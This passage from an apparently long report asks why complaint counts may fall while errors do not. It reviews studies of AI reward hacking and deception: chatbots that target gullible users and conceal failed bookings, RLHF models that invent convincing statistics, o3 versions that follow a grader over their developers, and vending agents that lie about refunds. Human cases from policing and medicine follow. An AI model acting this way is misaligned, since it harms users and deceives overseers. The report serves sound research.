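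### Finding the users who approve

Many people would disapprove of a chatbot that encouraged them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users approved of harmful encouragement, and the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot saw a short description of each user, which suggested that gameable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

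When only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. It learned to single them out even when the user descriptions did not call them gullible, as long as something else in the descriptions set them apart. Harm this concentrated is hard to find by sampling. An audit of 100 random conversations would include two gameable users on average, and would have about a 13 percent chance of including none.

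Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the steering route. The chatbot could not choose its users, but it could direct bad advice to the people who would reward it. Steering in the retailer example moved a fixed number of errors from one group to another, whereas the chatbot produced new errors for the people who liked them, so errors rose while bad ratings fell.

Williams and colleagues asked a version of the model trained with 10 percent gameable users to reason in a private scratchpad before replying. It almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, even though it had not used a scratchpad in training. Sometimes it misread the user's situation to make the justification fit. A reviewer who checked the scratchpad for an explicit plan to win approval would usually have found apparent concern for the user instead.

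### Simulated users and small models

The simulated users are the weakest part of this evidence. Language models played them according to instructions about what to like, so the results cannot show how many real people would reward a harmful reply. Williams and colleagues accept that the advice setting in particular is unrealistic. They mainly reply that a small minority of such users is enough, as the 2 percent result shows. That answers the objection that most people are sensible, but only if the chatbot has information that identifies the minority. The researchers supplied that information in the experiment, and a commercial chatbot might get it from its memory of earlier conversations.

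The objection has less force in the booking setting. Users don't have to be gullible to believe a false report about a tool they cannot see, and Advani found the same kind of false report among customer-service agents that had not been trained for this experiment. It is still unclear how users in the booking setting would rate the chatbot after discovering they had no ticket.

Williams and colleagues did not experiment on real users because repeatedly deploying and retraining the chatbots would have been expensive and, in settings such as drug use, ethically doubtful.

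The results also might not hold for larger models, since Llama-3-8B-Instruct is tiny by current standards. The researchers repeated the training on Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and harmful behavior again increased. They argue that the cause is imperfect feedback, so a more powerful training method should make manipulation more effective. But when they rewarded the chatbot over as many as ten steps of conversation, training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm, so their prediction remains unconfirmed. Larger models may also have learned firmer habits of honesty before such training begins, though KnownLieBench results suggest that these habits vary widely.

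### Convincing people without being right

Williams and colleagues also point to an experiment that did use real people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether ordinary training on human approval makes a model more accurate or only more convincing, and compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known correct answers.

In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge whether it worked. They could write and run their own tests. Wen and colleagues recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python, and paid them more for correct judgments.

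The training used cheaper substitutes for human approval rather than the evaluators' verdicts. For the reading task, one version learned from earlier judgments of similar arguments. Another learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare the answers of two chatbots. For the programming task, the system was rewarded for passing the two simplest available tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

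In all three cases, evaluators approved the trained model's output more often, although its accuracy barely improved. The table shows how often they accepted the model's output on questions it got wrong both before and after training. The last column shows the resulting fall in the noticing rate.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong output accepted before training | Wrong output accepted after training | Fall in noticing rate |
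|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% | 41% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% | 44% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% | 26% |

If nothing else changed, complaints about wrong output would fall by the percentages in the last column, even though the model would make no fewer errors. The evaluators did especially poorly on the reading task. They accepted 65 to 70 percent of the wrong answers, whereas a person choosing between the two possible answers by tossing a coin would accept half.

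Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained one did so more convincingly. In one case it made up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Its arguments also contradicted themselves less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, which pushed evaluators to rely on tests. Its faulty programs could pass every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 27 percent of the benchmark's own tests, while the original model's program for the same problem passed 58 percent but had a mistake that an evaluator could easily find.

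Carelessness by the evaluators does not explain the result. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output, 558 seconds on average instead of 540, and wrote slightly more tests. RLHF had this effect because the reward did not accurately measure correctness. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for actual correctness, it became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

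The time limits probably matter a great deal. Someone with an afternoon to check a program might not have been fooled, though many chatbot users spend less than three minutes on an answer. The programming reward was also deliberately crude. Wen and colleagues defend it by pointing out that its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between evaluators.

The researchers also tested a detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It identified faulty code almost perfectly when the code came from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage programs, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained for approval. So a developer cannot assume that a method for catching deliberate deception will also catch errors that training has made more convincing.

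### Whether people prefer to hear that they are right

Wen and colleagues' evaluators had no personal stake in the answers, but chatbot users often ask about their own behavior, and a wrong answer may then be more pleasant than the right one. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than other people did, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law. In one example described by The Decoder, someone asked about leaving trash hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular reply on Reddit was that the lack of bins means visitors should take their trash home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and blamed the park.

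Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. Even one conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair the relationship. Yet people trusted the sycophantic AI more and rated its answers more highly. A company that used user ratings to choose between sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers would therefore choose the sycophantic ones, even though they are more harmful.

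The person harmed by this advice may be the user's friend or partner, who never sees the conversation and cannot rate it. As with Prendergast's officials, the person who could complain is satisfied with the error.

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on these preferences. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, they show that an incentive for sycophancy is present, but not that a system has learned to pursue it. Whether a system learns to do so depends partly on how strongly the preference appears in the data developers use. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for the preference in three public datasets of human choices between chatbot answers. They used a language model to score how far each answer validated the user and, separately, whether the user's claim deserved validation. In a check on 299 examples,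 the model agreed with the majority of three human judges 92 percent of the time.

On average, people only slightly preferred the more validating answer. In HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer, the preferred answer was more validating in 35.5 percent of pairs and less validating in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture the values of people in five countries. In many cases the preference was reasonable because the user was right.

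The overall averages conceal large differences. When users made unfounded moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters preferred the more validating answer by 23.4 points, whereas raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less validating one. Chatbot Arena voters are the most like ordinary users of the three groups of raters, because they write their own questions. Their choices on these claims fit the results of Cheng and colleagues much better than the overall averages do. The contrast between the two groups suggests that a developer can weaken the incentive by changing who rates the answers and what it asks them to judge.

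A weak preference can still matter if training amplifies it, as Shapira and colleagues' theory predicts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested for amplification using AI judges instead of human raters. They picked 20 values likely to make a judge favor sycophancy, such as empathy and social harmony, and wrote scoring instructions that either emphasized or suppressed each one. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model under each kind of instruction. After 1,000 steps, the model trained with the values emphasized agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. This amplification was modest, and it came from values selected because they were likely to produce it. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

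Telling a model about its user had a larger effect. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points, without further training. This supports one assumption behind the 2 percent result, that a chatbot can use personal information to decide whom to agree with. However, the profiles described invented people, and the models were not responding to ratings from them.

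### Following whatever the grader rewards

In training, a model could learn to hide booking errors or flatter people as separate habits. It could also learn a more general strategy of working out how it will be scored and acting accordingly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this strategy in OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They used versions saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. An automatic grader, not users, supplied the rewards in that run.

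Models that follow the grader's preferences and models that follow their developers' preferences behave identically when those preferences match. Højmark and colleagues therefore made the preferences conflict by training two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. Simply telling a model that the grader wanted something else would not have worked well, because capable models often suspect a test and give the answer they think the evaluator hopes for.

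Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although they needed it to complete a coding task. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader in both columns, even though it had learned in each case that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. In a second test, where the model could falsify figures in a report, the difference was again small for the early version and large for the late one.

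The models also followed the grader's preferences on matters other than honesty. Højmark and colleagues tested trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, in which the grader's preference conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their choices changed much less when two of the other parties disagreed. The trend toward the grader was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

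A model with this general tendency might look for a way to reduce complaints without any training on them, if it inferred from its instructions that the company judged it by complaint figures. More encouragingly, the late version broke its promise only 9 percent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A company that rewarded accurate reports might therefore get them, at least where the model thought somebody would check.

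Højmark and colleagues studied versions that OpenAI did not release, and safety training might have changed the results. Both sets of invented documents also had the side effect of making the early version break fewer promises than before, probably because they drew its attention to honesty in general. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either copy's rate alone.

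### When refund requests carry no penalty

Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers do not publish what happens when they train their newest models on user ratings. Outsiders have instead watched finished models run a simulated business that receives complaints. In the Vending-Bench 2 benchmark, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gives a model $500 and a vending machine to run for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI, the model has to deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds, and its score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs.

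Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, set a record in early 2026 with an average of about $8,000. TechRadar reports that the model agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar and then kept the money, reasoning that "every dollar matters". Claude World quotes the model's review of its year, which listed "Refund Avoidance" as a successful strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars.

Later models did not follow a steady trend. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 and another model, Mythos Preview, also lied about paying refunds, but that Opus 4.8 did not. Opus 4.8 earned much less, mainly because it fell for scams, negotiated badly and left its machine half empty. When it declined to act unethically, its reasoning usually concerned possible punishment, whereas an older model had cited ethics. Its good behavior might therefore not last in a business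 where it saw no risk of punishment. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described a model that reasoned it could skip a payment to customers because they were only part of the simulation.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mostly ignored refund requests in July 2026, in a version of the simulation where several models compete. Over six runs, Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and computation because there was no clear penalty. The models could report misconduct to a management address, but every report received the same automatic reply and led to no action.

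GPT-5.6 Sol won even though it paid roughly $109 in refunds per run. According to TechFeed, it finished with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000. This does not show that refunds help a business, because the competitors differed in many other ways.

These simulations measure how models behave when customer complaints have no consequences for them. Andon Labs told the models to do whatever it took to maximize their balance. Ignoring an email saves money, but it would be a poor way to reduce complaints because the customer can write again. A false promise of a refund would work better, but Opus 4.6 seems to have decided against paying only after making the promise, and nothing suggests that it was trying to quiet the customer. Many of the models also knew that they were in a simulation, and might treat real customers better.

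### What nobody has trained a model to do

Experiments have most directly tested whether AI systems learn to hide errors. Training on approval taught the booking chatbot to conceal that a tool had failed, and it made real evaluators worse at spotting wrong answers. There is also good evidence that such training can teach a model to win approval by agreeing with people and persuading them.

It is still unknown whether training a system on complaints would teach it to placate people who already have a grievance, for example with warmer apologies, token vouchers or promises that nobody keeps. The booking chatbot mostly kept users from learning about errors, so it seldom dealt with anyone who was angry about one. The service agents in KnownLieBench defended wrongful refusals, but they were following private instructions and had not been trained on complaints.

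The evidence on steering is also incomplete, because neither Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot nor Krueger and colleagues' news recommender could refuse customers, close their accounts or send likely complainers to better service.

None of these experiments directly tested friction. The simulated users rated every conversation and the human evaluators judged every output they saw, so the filing rate was 100 percent by design, and a model could influence the verdicts but not prevent them. The booking chatbot's requests for more details and the unanswered emails about vending machines somewhat resemble the delays that make people give up, but neither model was rewarded for making a complaint harder to record.

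Researchers could build such an experiment without much difficulty by giving a customer-service agent control over the complaint form, including which questions it asks and whether a message counts as a complaint or an inquiry. The simulated customers would have limited patience, and the agent would lose reward for each recorded complaint. A database the agent could not edit would show which decisions were wrong, as in the benchmark Advani used. The researchers could then see whether the agent first reduced its errors or lengthened the form.

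The result would depend on how patient the researchers made the simulated customers. The experiment could show that a model learns to make complaining harder when that raises its reward, but not how many real people would give up. Estimating that number requires evidence from people who faced real obstacles to complaining.

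## Field and natural experiments in human institutions

To find out how many people a hurdle deters, a researcher has to compare people who face different hurdles but otherwise similar conditions. In a field experiment, researchers randomly assign real people to different treatments. In a natural experiment, they study an event, such as a new law or an office move, that changed conditions for some people but not others. In the best of these studies, one step between an error and a complaint changes while the other steps stay nearly fixed. Few experiments on AI systems isolate a step this way with real users.

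### A longer trip to complain

People in Chicago can start a complaint against a police officer by telephone, by mail or online. From the end of 2010, however, the city's oversight agency investigated a complaint only if the person also came to its office and signed a sworn statement. Otherwise it closed the case, and nothing stayed on the officer's disciplinary record. In December 2011 the agency moved about five miles, from a rented office near two subway lines on the South Side to a city-owned building on the Near West Side that was accessible by bus but not by subway. The move made the trip longer for people on the South Side and shorter for those near the new office.

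Ba (2020), in *Going the Extra Mile*, used the complaint office's move to measure how distance affects complaints. When the distance grew by one standard deviation, people were 6.2 percent less likely to sign a serious complaint, such as one about excessive force or an illegal search, and 16.3 percent less likely to sign a complaint that the police had failed to provide a service. The office's address does not affect whether people notice misconduct or whom they blame for it, so these declines reflect a change in the filing rate. The figures exclude anyone who gave up before starting a complaint because of the trip, so the full effect may be larger.

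Complaints about incidents farther from the office were also more likely to succeed, although this result was statistically significant only in Black residential areas. The trip may have deterred people with weaker cases, or officers may have behaved worse where people were less likely to complain. Ba also found some support for the second explanation. In non-white areas, police used force more often the farther they were from the office, and in Black areas they also injured more civilians. If some of that additional force was unjustified, distance increased errors while reducing complaints.

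The main threat to this conclusion is that something else may have changed in the same neighborhoods at about the same time. Ba checked for this with falsification tests, which look for an effect where the move could not have caused one, and found only small and statistically insignificant effects. Because police sometimes use force lawfully, the increase in force is not a count of errors.

Ba also used a statistical model to estimate what would happen if the agency dropped the signature requirement. Investigations would rise by 38 percent for complaints about poor service and by 5 percent for serious complaints. The number of successful complaints about service would rise by 8.1 percent, while the success rate of brutality allegations would fall by 9.8 percent. So the requirement seems to screen out some weak allegations of brutality, but it also stops sound complaints from people who wanted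 help.

However, whether a complaint is upheld is a poor guide to its merit. Investigators upheld 30.4 percent of allegations of constitutional violations from white complainants but only 2.7 percent of those from Black complainants, even though Ba estimates that Black complainants would give up twice as much time as white complainants to complete a complaint.

### Apologies that reveal the error

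An apology emailed after a late ride doesn't change how late the ride was, so an experiment with such emails holds the number of errors fixed. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) reports one with 1.5 million Uber riders in six large American markets. A trip counted as late if it was among the latest 5 percent in its city, which usually meant arriving 10 to 15 minutes after the app's estimate. An hour after a late trip, each rider randomly received nothing, one of three apologies, a $5 coupon, or both an apology and a coupon.

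An apology alone did not significantly change riders' spending with Uber over the next week, and after 84 days it had reduced their spending by about 1 percent. A coupon alone raised spending in the first week by about 1.5 percent, even after subtracting the coupon's value, and adding an apology made little difference. Among riders who had three late rides, those who received a third apology with a coupon spent less than those who received only two apologies. Halperin and colleagues think that people hear an apology as a promise to do better, and that breaking the promise is worse for the company than never making it.

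Only about 30 percent of riders opened the emails, so an apology that everyone read might have had a larger effect. A bigger limitation here is that the experiment measured loyalty rather than complaints. Uber kept records of support tickets, and the researchers used earlier tickets to make their groups comparable, but the outcomes they report are spending, trips and tips. A rider might switch to a competitor without complaining.

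Halperin and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment by Abeler and colleagues on an auction website, where an apology worked better than money at improving customers' ratings of the seller. Halperin and colleagues suggest that customers lose little by changing a rating, and that they may have seen the money as a bribe because the seller offered it in exchange for the change. Because it measured ratings, this experiment comes closer to the placating route than the Uber experiment does. Together, the two experiments suggest that a company judged by its ratings could improve them with apologies that do nothing to keep its customers.

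People can also learn from an apology about an error they had missed. Uber wrote in the subject line of one email that the trip had taken longer than estimated, which some riders may not have noticed. This matters much more in medicine, where patients often cannot tell an error from bad luck.

American courts have generally let patients use a doctor's apology as evidence of fault, so lawyers advised doctors not to apologize. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia have passed laws to keep such apologies out of court, in the hope that doctors would apologize more and patients would sue less. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, tested this with a malpractice insurer's records from 2004 to 2011 on about 90 percent of the country's physicians in one undisclosed specialty. According to a 2016 draft, 24 states adopted such a law during those years, so the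 researchers could compare physicians in states with and without one as the laws spread.

The laws made no substantial difference for physicians who regularly performed surgery. For other physicians, the number of claims did not change, but Newswise reports that each claim was 46 percent more likely to become a lawsuit and that payouts more than doubled. McMichael and colleagues argue that patients can recognize a surgical mistake, such as a sponge left in the body, on their own, but may learn of an overlooked symptom only when the doctor apologizes. If so, laws meant to lower the grievance rate instead raised the noticing rate.

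The main weakness of this explanation is that the records show which states had a law but not which doctors apologized. Also, if apologies had revealed many hidden errors, total claims should have risen, but they did not. Apologies may instead have convinced patients who would have made a claim anyway that their case was strong enough for court.

Other evidence on apology laws is mixed. The review *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* describes work by Ho and Liu in which payments to patients were 13 percent lower in states with these laws. But their data included only cases that ended in a payment, so they could not show whether the laws led more patients to sue. *Insuring Apologies* (McMichael, 2021) found that the laws raised malpractice insurance premiums by 10 to 16 percent in three specialties, which suggests that insurers expected to pay more.

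Most of these laws protect expressions of sympathy but not explanations of what went wrong, so they encourage doctors to comfort patients without informing them. This is close to placating patients, and even this did not reliably prevent lawsuits.

### Admitting errors and paying for them

From July 2001, the University of Michigan Health System investigated each malpractice claim. If it found an error, it admitted fault and offered compensation. If it found none, it explained why and defended itself in court if necessary. It also looked for injuries that patients had not raised, partly by asking staff to report them. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compares claims before the program began with claims after it was fully running in February 2003. The table shows monthly averages per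 100,000 patient visits and hospital stays.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 7.03 | 4.52 | −36% |
| Claims that became lawsuits | 2.13 | 0.75 | −65% |
| Other claims | 4.90 | 3.77 | −23%, not statistically significant |

Telling patients about errors raises the noticing rate, which should increase claims if nothing else changes. Claims fell, even though the total included cases the hospital had started by disclosing an error. The median time to settle a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95, and the hospital's spending on both compensation and legal costs fell by about 60 percent relative to its revenue. Most likely, patients who got an answer and an offer early had less reason to sue. That would lower the count by resolving grievances, which is not one of the four routes.

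The study had no comparison hospital, which is the main threat to its conclusion. Malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years, and the state had restricted such lawsuits in 1994. The hospital's actuaries had predicted from earlier experience that its claim rate would stay level, but the actual rate was more than 25 percent below their prediction. Even if the program caused the whole difference, it may have done so partly by reducing errors, because the hospital linked its investigations to efforts to make care safer.

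Staff reported 15,650 incidents in the 2008 fiscal year, up from 2,660 in 2001. If the hospital had been hiding errors, one would expect reports to fall. But reports had already more than quadrupled between 1998 and 1999, before the program began, and not every reported incident necessarily involved an error.

The hospital also paid fewer patients, about 32 a year, down from 53. Kachalia and colleagues acknowledge that the drop may raise concern that the hospital did not disclose every error, but they suggest that there may have been fewer injuries or fewer people who wanted money. An audit of medical records could have shown which explanation was right, but the study did not include one.

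Disclosure may work only when a hospital backs it with an investigation and an offer. *Breaking the Silence* (2025), a study of nurses in Saudi Arabia, cites research on a 2002 Pennsylvania law meant to increase disclosure. The number of claims per 1,000 admissions did not change.

### Surgeons who choose healthier patients

The best field evidence on steering concerns deaths, not complaints. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began to publish "report cards" on deaths after heart bypass surgery for each hospital and, later, each surgeon. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient learns more than the state's database records. A surgeon could therefore improve a score by declining patients who were sicker than the data indicated.

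Suppose a surgeon has 100 candidates who look alike in the database. Eighty have a 1 percent risk of dying after the operation, and the other 20 have a 10 percent risk, which would rise to 20 percent without surgery. If the surgeon operates on everyone, 2.8 patients die on average. If the surgeon turns away the 20 sicker patients, the published death rate falls from 2.8 percent to 1 percent, but the average number of deaths among the original 100 rises from 2.8 to 4.8.

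Dranove, Kessler and colleagues looked for this pattern in *Is More Information Better?* (2003), using national data on elderly patients from 1987 to 1994 to compare trends in the two states with trends elsewhere. They could not rely on deaths among bypass patients, because surgeons chose those patients. So they also followed everyone who went to a hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they later had the operation. Because a heart attack is an emergency, a surgeon's report card is unlikely to affect who arrives with one.

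After the report cards appeared, surgeons in the two states performed more bypass operations but shifted them from sicker patients to healthier ones. Costs rose and patients' health got worse overall, especially among the sickest. In an earlier survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 percent of cardiac surgeons said they had accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

Report cards also did some good by improving the match between patients and hospitals. Earlier studies of New York had found large improvements in the quality of care, but they mostly counted deaths among people who had the operation. A retailer's complaint rate can improve in a similarly misleading way if the retailer drives away frequent complainers.

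The conclusion depends on the assumption that care in New York and Pennsylvania would otherwise have followed the same trend as in other states. It also covers only the first few years, and hospitals may have needed longer to improve their care. Deaths also differ from complaints in that a hospital cannot reduce them by persuading patients, so surgeons who wanted better scores had fewer alternatives to steering than an organization judged by complaints would have.

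### Los Angeles officers who drove past crimes

Prendergast's model predicts that when superiors take complaints more seriously, officials will give in to people who might complain. *Drive and Wave* (Prendergast, 2021) examines a police department that began to take complaints much more seriously and later reversed the change.

In 1997 a scandal broke over an anti-gang squad in the Rampart area of Los Angeles. One officer had robbed a bank and another had stolen three kilograms of cocaine from the evidence room. Courts eventually overturned more than 100 convictions. From 1998, the police department sent every complaint against an officer to its Internal Affairs Division. Recorded complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 9,244 in 2000. Officers could not get a promotion or a transfer while a case was open, and in 1999 the average investigation took almost nine months. The department fired 60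 officers in 1998, up from an average of 13 a year between 1992 and 1997.

In November 2002, with the backlog out of control, the department let commanding officers dismiss complaints they considered frivolous. It did not publicize the change. The number of complaints it upheld, including those from inside the department, fell from 5,105 in 2002 to 1,899 in 2005, and it upheld fewer serious accusations too. In the last quarters of 2006, 2007 and 2008, the department upheld only 41 of 2,095 complaints from the public about discrimination, racial profiling, unauthorized force and discourtesy.

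Arrest rates closely tracked changes in the rules. The number of arrests per reported crime fell by 40 percent between 1998 and 2002 and returned to its 1998 level by 2006. For serious crimes, such as robbery and burglary, it fell by 29 percent and regained about half of the loss. Narcotics arrests, which usually depend on an officer seeing something and deciding to act, fell by 45 percent and then recovered completely. Officers called this less active policing "drive and wave". An independent panel that reviewed the scandal, quoted in ProMarket, heard repeatedly that officers without a radio call would often just "smile and wave".

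The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, by comparison, did not change its complaint rules, and its ratio of arrests to crimes varied by no more than 4 percent after 1998. The same swing did not appear at the nine sheriff's stations surrounded by areas that the city police patrol, or in arrests by the FBI and the California Highway Patrol inside the city. Within the city police, the ratio fell at 17 of 18 stations. When Prendergast compared serious crimes station by station, the average drop was 26 percent with every type of crime weighted equally and 12 percent with common crimes weighted more heavily.

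The scandal itself could have hurt officers' morale or made the public less willing to help them, which is the main threat to the inference for the years after 1998. This threat is less serious for the reversal, because the public did not know that the rules had changed. But the department also got a new chief, William Bratton, a few weeks before the 2002 change, and he may have caused some of the recovery. Arrest data start only in 1997, so they give little evidence of what was normal before the first change.

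Withdrawal seems to have increased homicides. Homicides in the city rose by 49 percent between 1998 and 2002, while those in the sheriff's areas stayed level. City homicides then fell by 30 percent over the next three years. Prendergast is cautious about this result because homicides had followed different trends in the two areas before 1998.

The strict rules may also have protected people. After the department relaxed them, use of force per serious crime rose by more than a third, and street stops rose from about 587,000 in 2002 to about 869,000 in 2004. Some of the arrests that officers stopped making under the strict rules may have depended on excessive force.

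Prendergast uses a simple model to explain how stricter oversight can first improve policing and then lead officers to withdraw. An officer can do nothing, act lawfully or use excessive force. Acting lawfully is also risky, because an encounter may get out of hand or an investigator may mistake it for abuse.

Suppose acting lawfully earns an officer 5 points, and using excessive force earns 10 because it leads to more arrests. A penalty subtracts 100 points. Lawful encounters look like abuse 20 percent of the time, and abusive ones 80 percent of the time. An officer who does nothing has a 2 percent chance of a penalty for neglect. The table shows the officer's average score, where "strictness" is the chance that apparent abuse leads to a penalty.

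| Strictness | Do nothing | Act lawfully | Use excessive force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2 | 4 | 6 |
| 20% | −2 | 1 | −6 |
| 50% | −2 | −5 | −30 |

The officer's best choice changes from excessive force to lawful action and then to doing nothing. At 50 percent strictness, the department could make lawful action the best choice again by raising the chance of a penalty for neglect above 5 percent.

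Crime victims could create that pressure by complaining about neglect, but they rarely know whether the police neglected their case. Only about a fifth of serious crimes in Los Angeles led to an arrest, so a victim could not assume that the police had not tried just because they arrested no one. Of the 71 complaints of neglect of duty that the department upheld in the first quarter of 2005, only 9 concerned a failure to investigate properly, and most of the rest concerned internal procedures.

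### Is withdrawal a fifth route?

An officer who drives past a drug deal gives the suspect nothing to complain about. The officer does not hide an error from the suspect, make complaining harder or calm anyone down. In the formula for complaints, driving past looks like a reduction in N, the number of decisions, which none of the four routes relies on.

If N includes only stops and arrests, withdrawal is a fifth route. But it would lower only the number of complaints, not the number per arrest, and the department would seem to have made fewer errors just because it did less. Deciding not to act is also a decision, and the review panel considered it improper for an officer to ignore a crime. If N includes every situation in which an officer ought to consider acting, withdrawal leaves N unchanged and shifts errors from suspects, who know what an officer did to them, to crime victims, who seldom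 know what an officer failed to do.

Withdrawal is therefore best understood as a form of steering, made easier by a low noticing rate. It differs from the retailer's steering because the kind of error changes as well as the person who suffers it. Police make fewer wrongful searches but neglect more burglaries. Adding these errors together requires judging how bad each one is, so people who disagree about policing will disagree about whether the total rose.

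Withdrawal is not always an error. An officer who gives up unjustified searches makes fewer arrests, but so does one who ignores burglaries, and a supervisor cannot tell them apart from arrest figures. Checking a sample of arrests would not help, because the sample would leave out the neglected cases. Prendergast suggests checking a random sample of unsolved cases to see whether officers followed them up.

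The Los Angeles figures do not show that withdrawal reduced the department's complaints. The department recorded between 6,800 and 9,300 complaints a year from 1998 to 2001, while arrests were falling, and about 5,700 in both 2003 and 2005, while arrests were recovering. The stricter system probably encouraged more people to complain and recorded complaints that the old one had missed, which would mask any reduction. For an individual officer, fewer encounters presumably meant fewer complaints, and officers thought so too. In a 2003 survey, more than 90 percent agreed that the threat of complaints kept police from being proactive on the street.

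### What carries over to AI systems

The findings about people who complain carry over best to AI systems, because users have the same limits on their time and knowledge. The effects probably differ in size. A visit to a distant office is a greater burden than a web form, but a wrong answer from a chatbot usually matters less than a police officer's misconduct. In Chicago, people gave up more readily on complaints about poor service than on complaints about abuse, so even a small hurdle might stop many complaints about a chatbot.

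Withdrawal could also occur in AI systems when the people harmed by inaction don't know about it. Suppose a hospital trains a mammogram-reading AI system to draw fewer complaints. A woman called back for unnecessary tests learns within weeks that she didn't need them, and may complain. A woman whose cancer the system misses may not find out for years, and may never learn that it was visible on the scan. The system could therefore reduce complaints by calling back fewer women. Refusing to answer would do less to reduce complaints about a chatbot, because the user sees the refusal immediately and can complain about it.

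An AI system would change much faster than a police department. Arrests in Los Angeles did not fall sharply until 2000, two years after the rules changed, partly because investigations were slow and officers needed time to learn how a complaint could affect their careers. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on user ratings became harmful within a few rounds of training. An AI system can also change for all users at once, so there may be no equivalent of a neighboring department to compare it with unless the developer keeps an older version running for some users. But a developer who notices the problem can restore the older version in a day, whereas arrests in Los Angeles took about four years to recover.

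People in human institutions also respond differently to the same pressure. More than a third of the surgeons in the survey did not say they had turned to healthier patients, and a sick patient whom one surgeon declined could try another. If a hospital network used one AI system to decide who was fit for surgery, a patient turned away at one hospital would probably get the same answer at the others.

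## Records and cases from systems in use

Complaint records alone do not show how many errors went unreported. To find out, someone has to find errors another way and then check which ones led to complaints. Hospitals are a good place to do this because doctors can reread a patient's file years later and judge whether the treatment did harm.

### Injured patients who never complain

In a national study in New Zealand, reviewers examined the records of 6,579 hospital stays from 1998. They found 850 adverse events, which are injuries caused by medical care rather than the illness. Researchers then looked for these injuries in the files of the Health and Disability Commissioner, an independent ombudsman for health care complaints. Only 3 of the 850, or 0.4 percent, had led to a complaint to the Commissioner.

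An adverse event is not always an error, since correct treatment can also injure people. The nearest equivalent to errors is the 48 injuries that were both serious and preventable. Two of those (4 percent) led to complaints, but with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 14 percent. Some patients may also have complained to the hospital instead of to the Commissioner.

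The odds of a complaint were 11 times higher after a patient suffered a serious permanent injury than after a temporary one, and 18 times higher after a patient died. Complaints are therefore a good place to look for serious failures. But the odds were about 80 percent lower for elderly patients than for younger ones, and about 70 percent lower for patients of Pacific ethnicity and for people from the most deprived areas.

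With differences this large, complaints can fall a long way while injuries stay the same. Suppose elderly patients suffer half of a hospital's injuries and, when injured, complain a fifth as often as others. If their share of injuries rises to three quarters, complaints will fall by a third. An aging population would have this effect even if the hospital didn't steer anyone.

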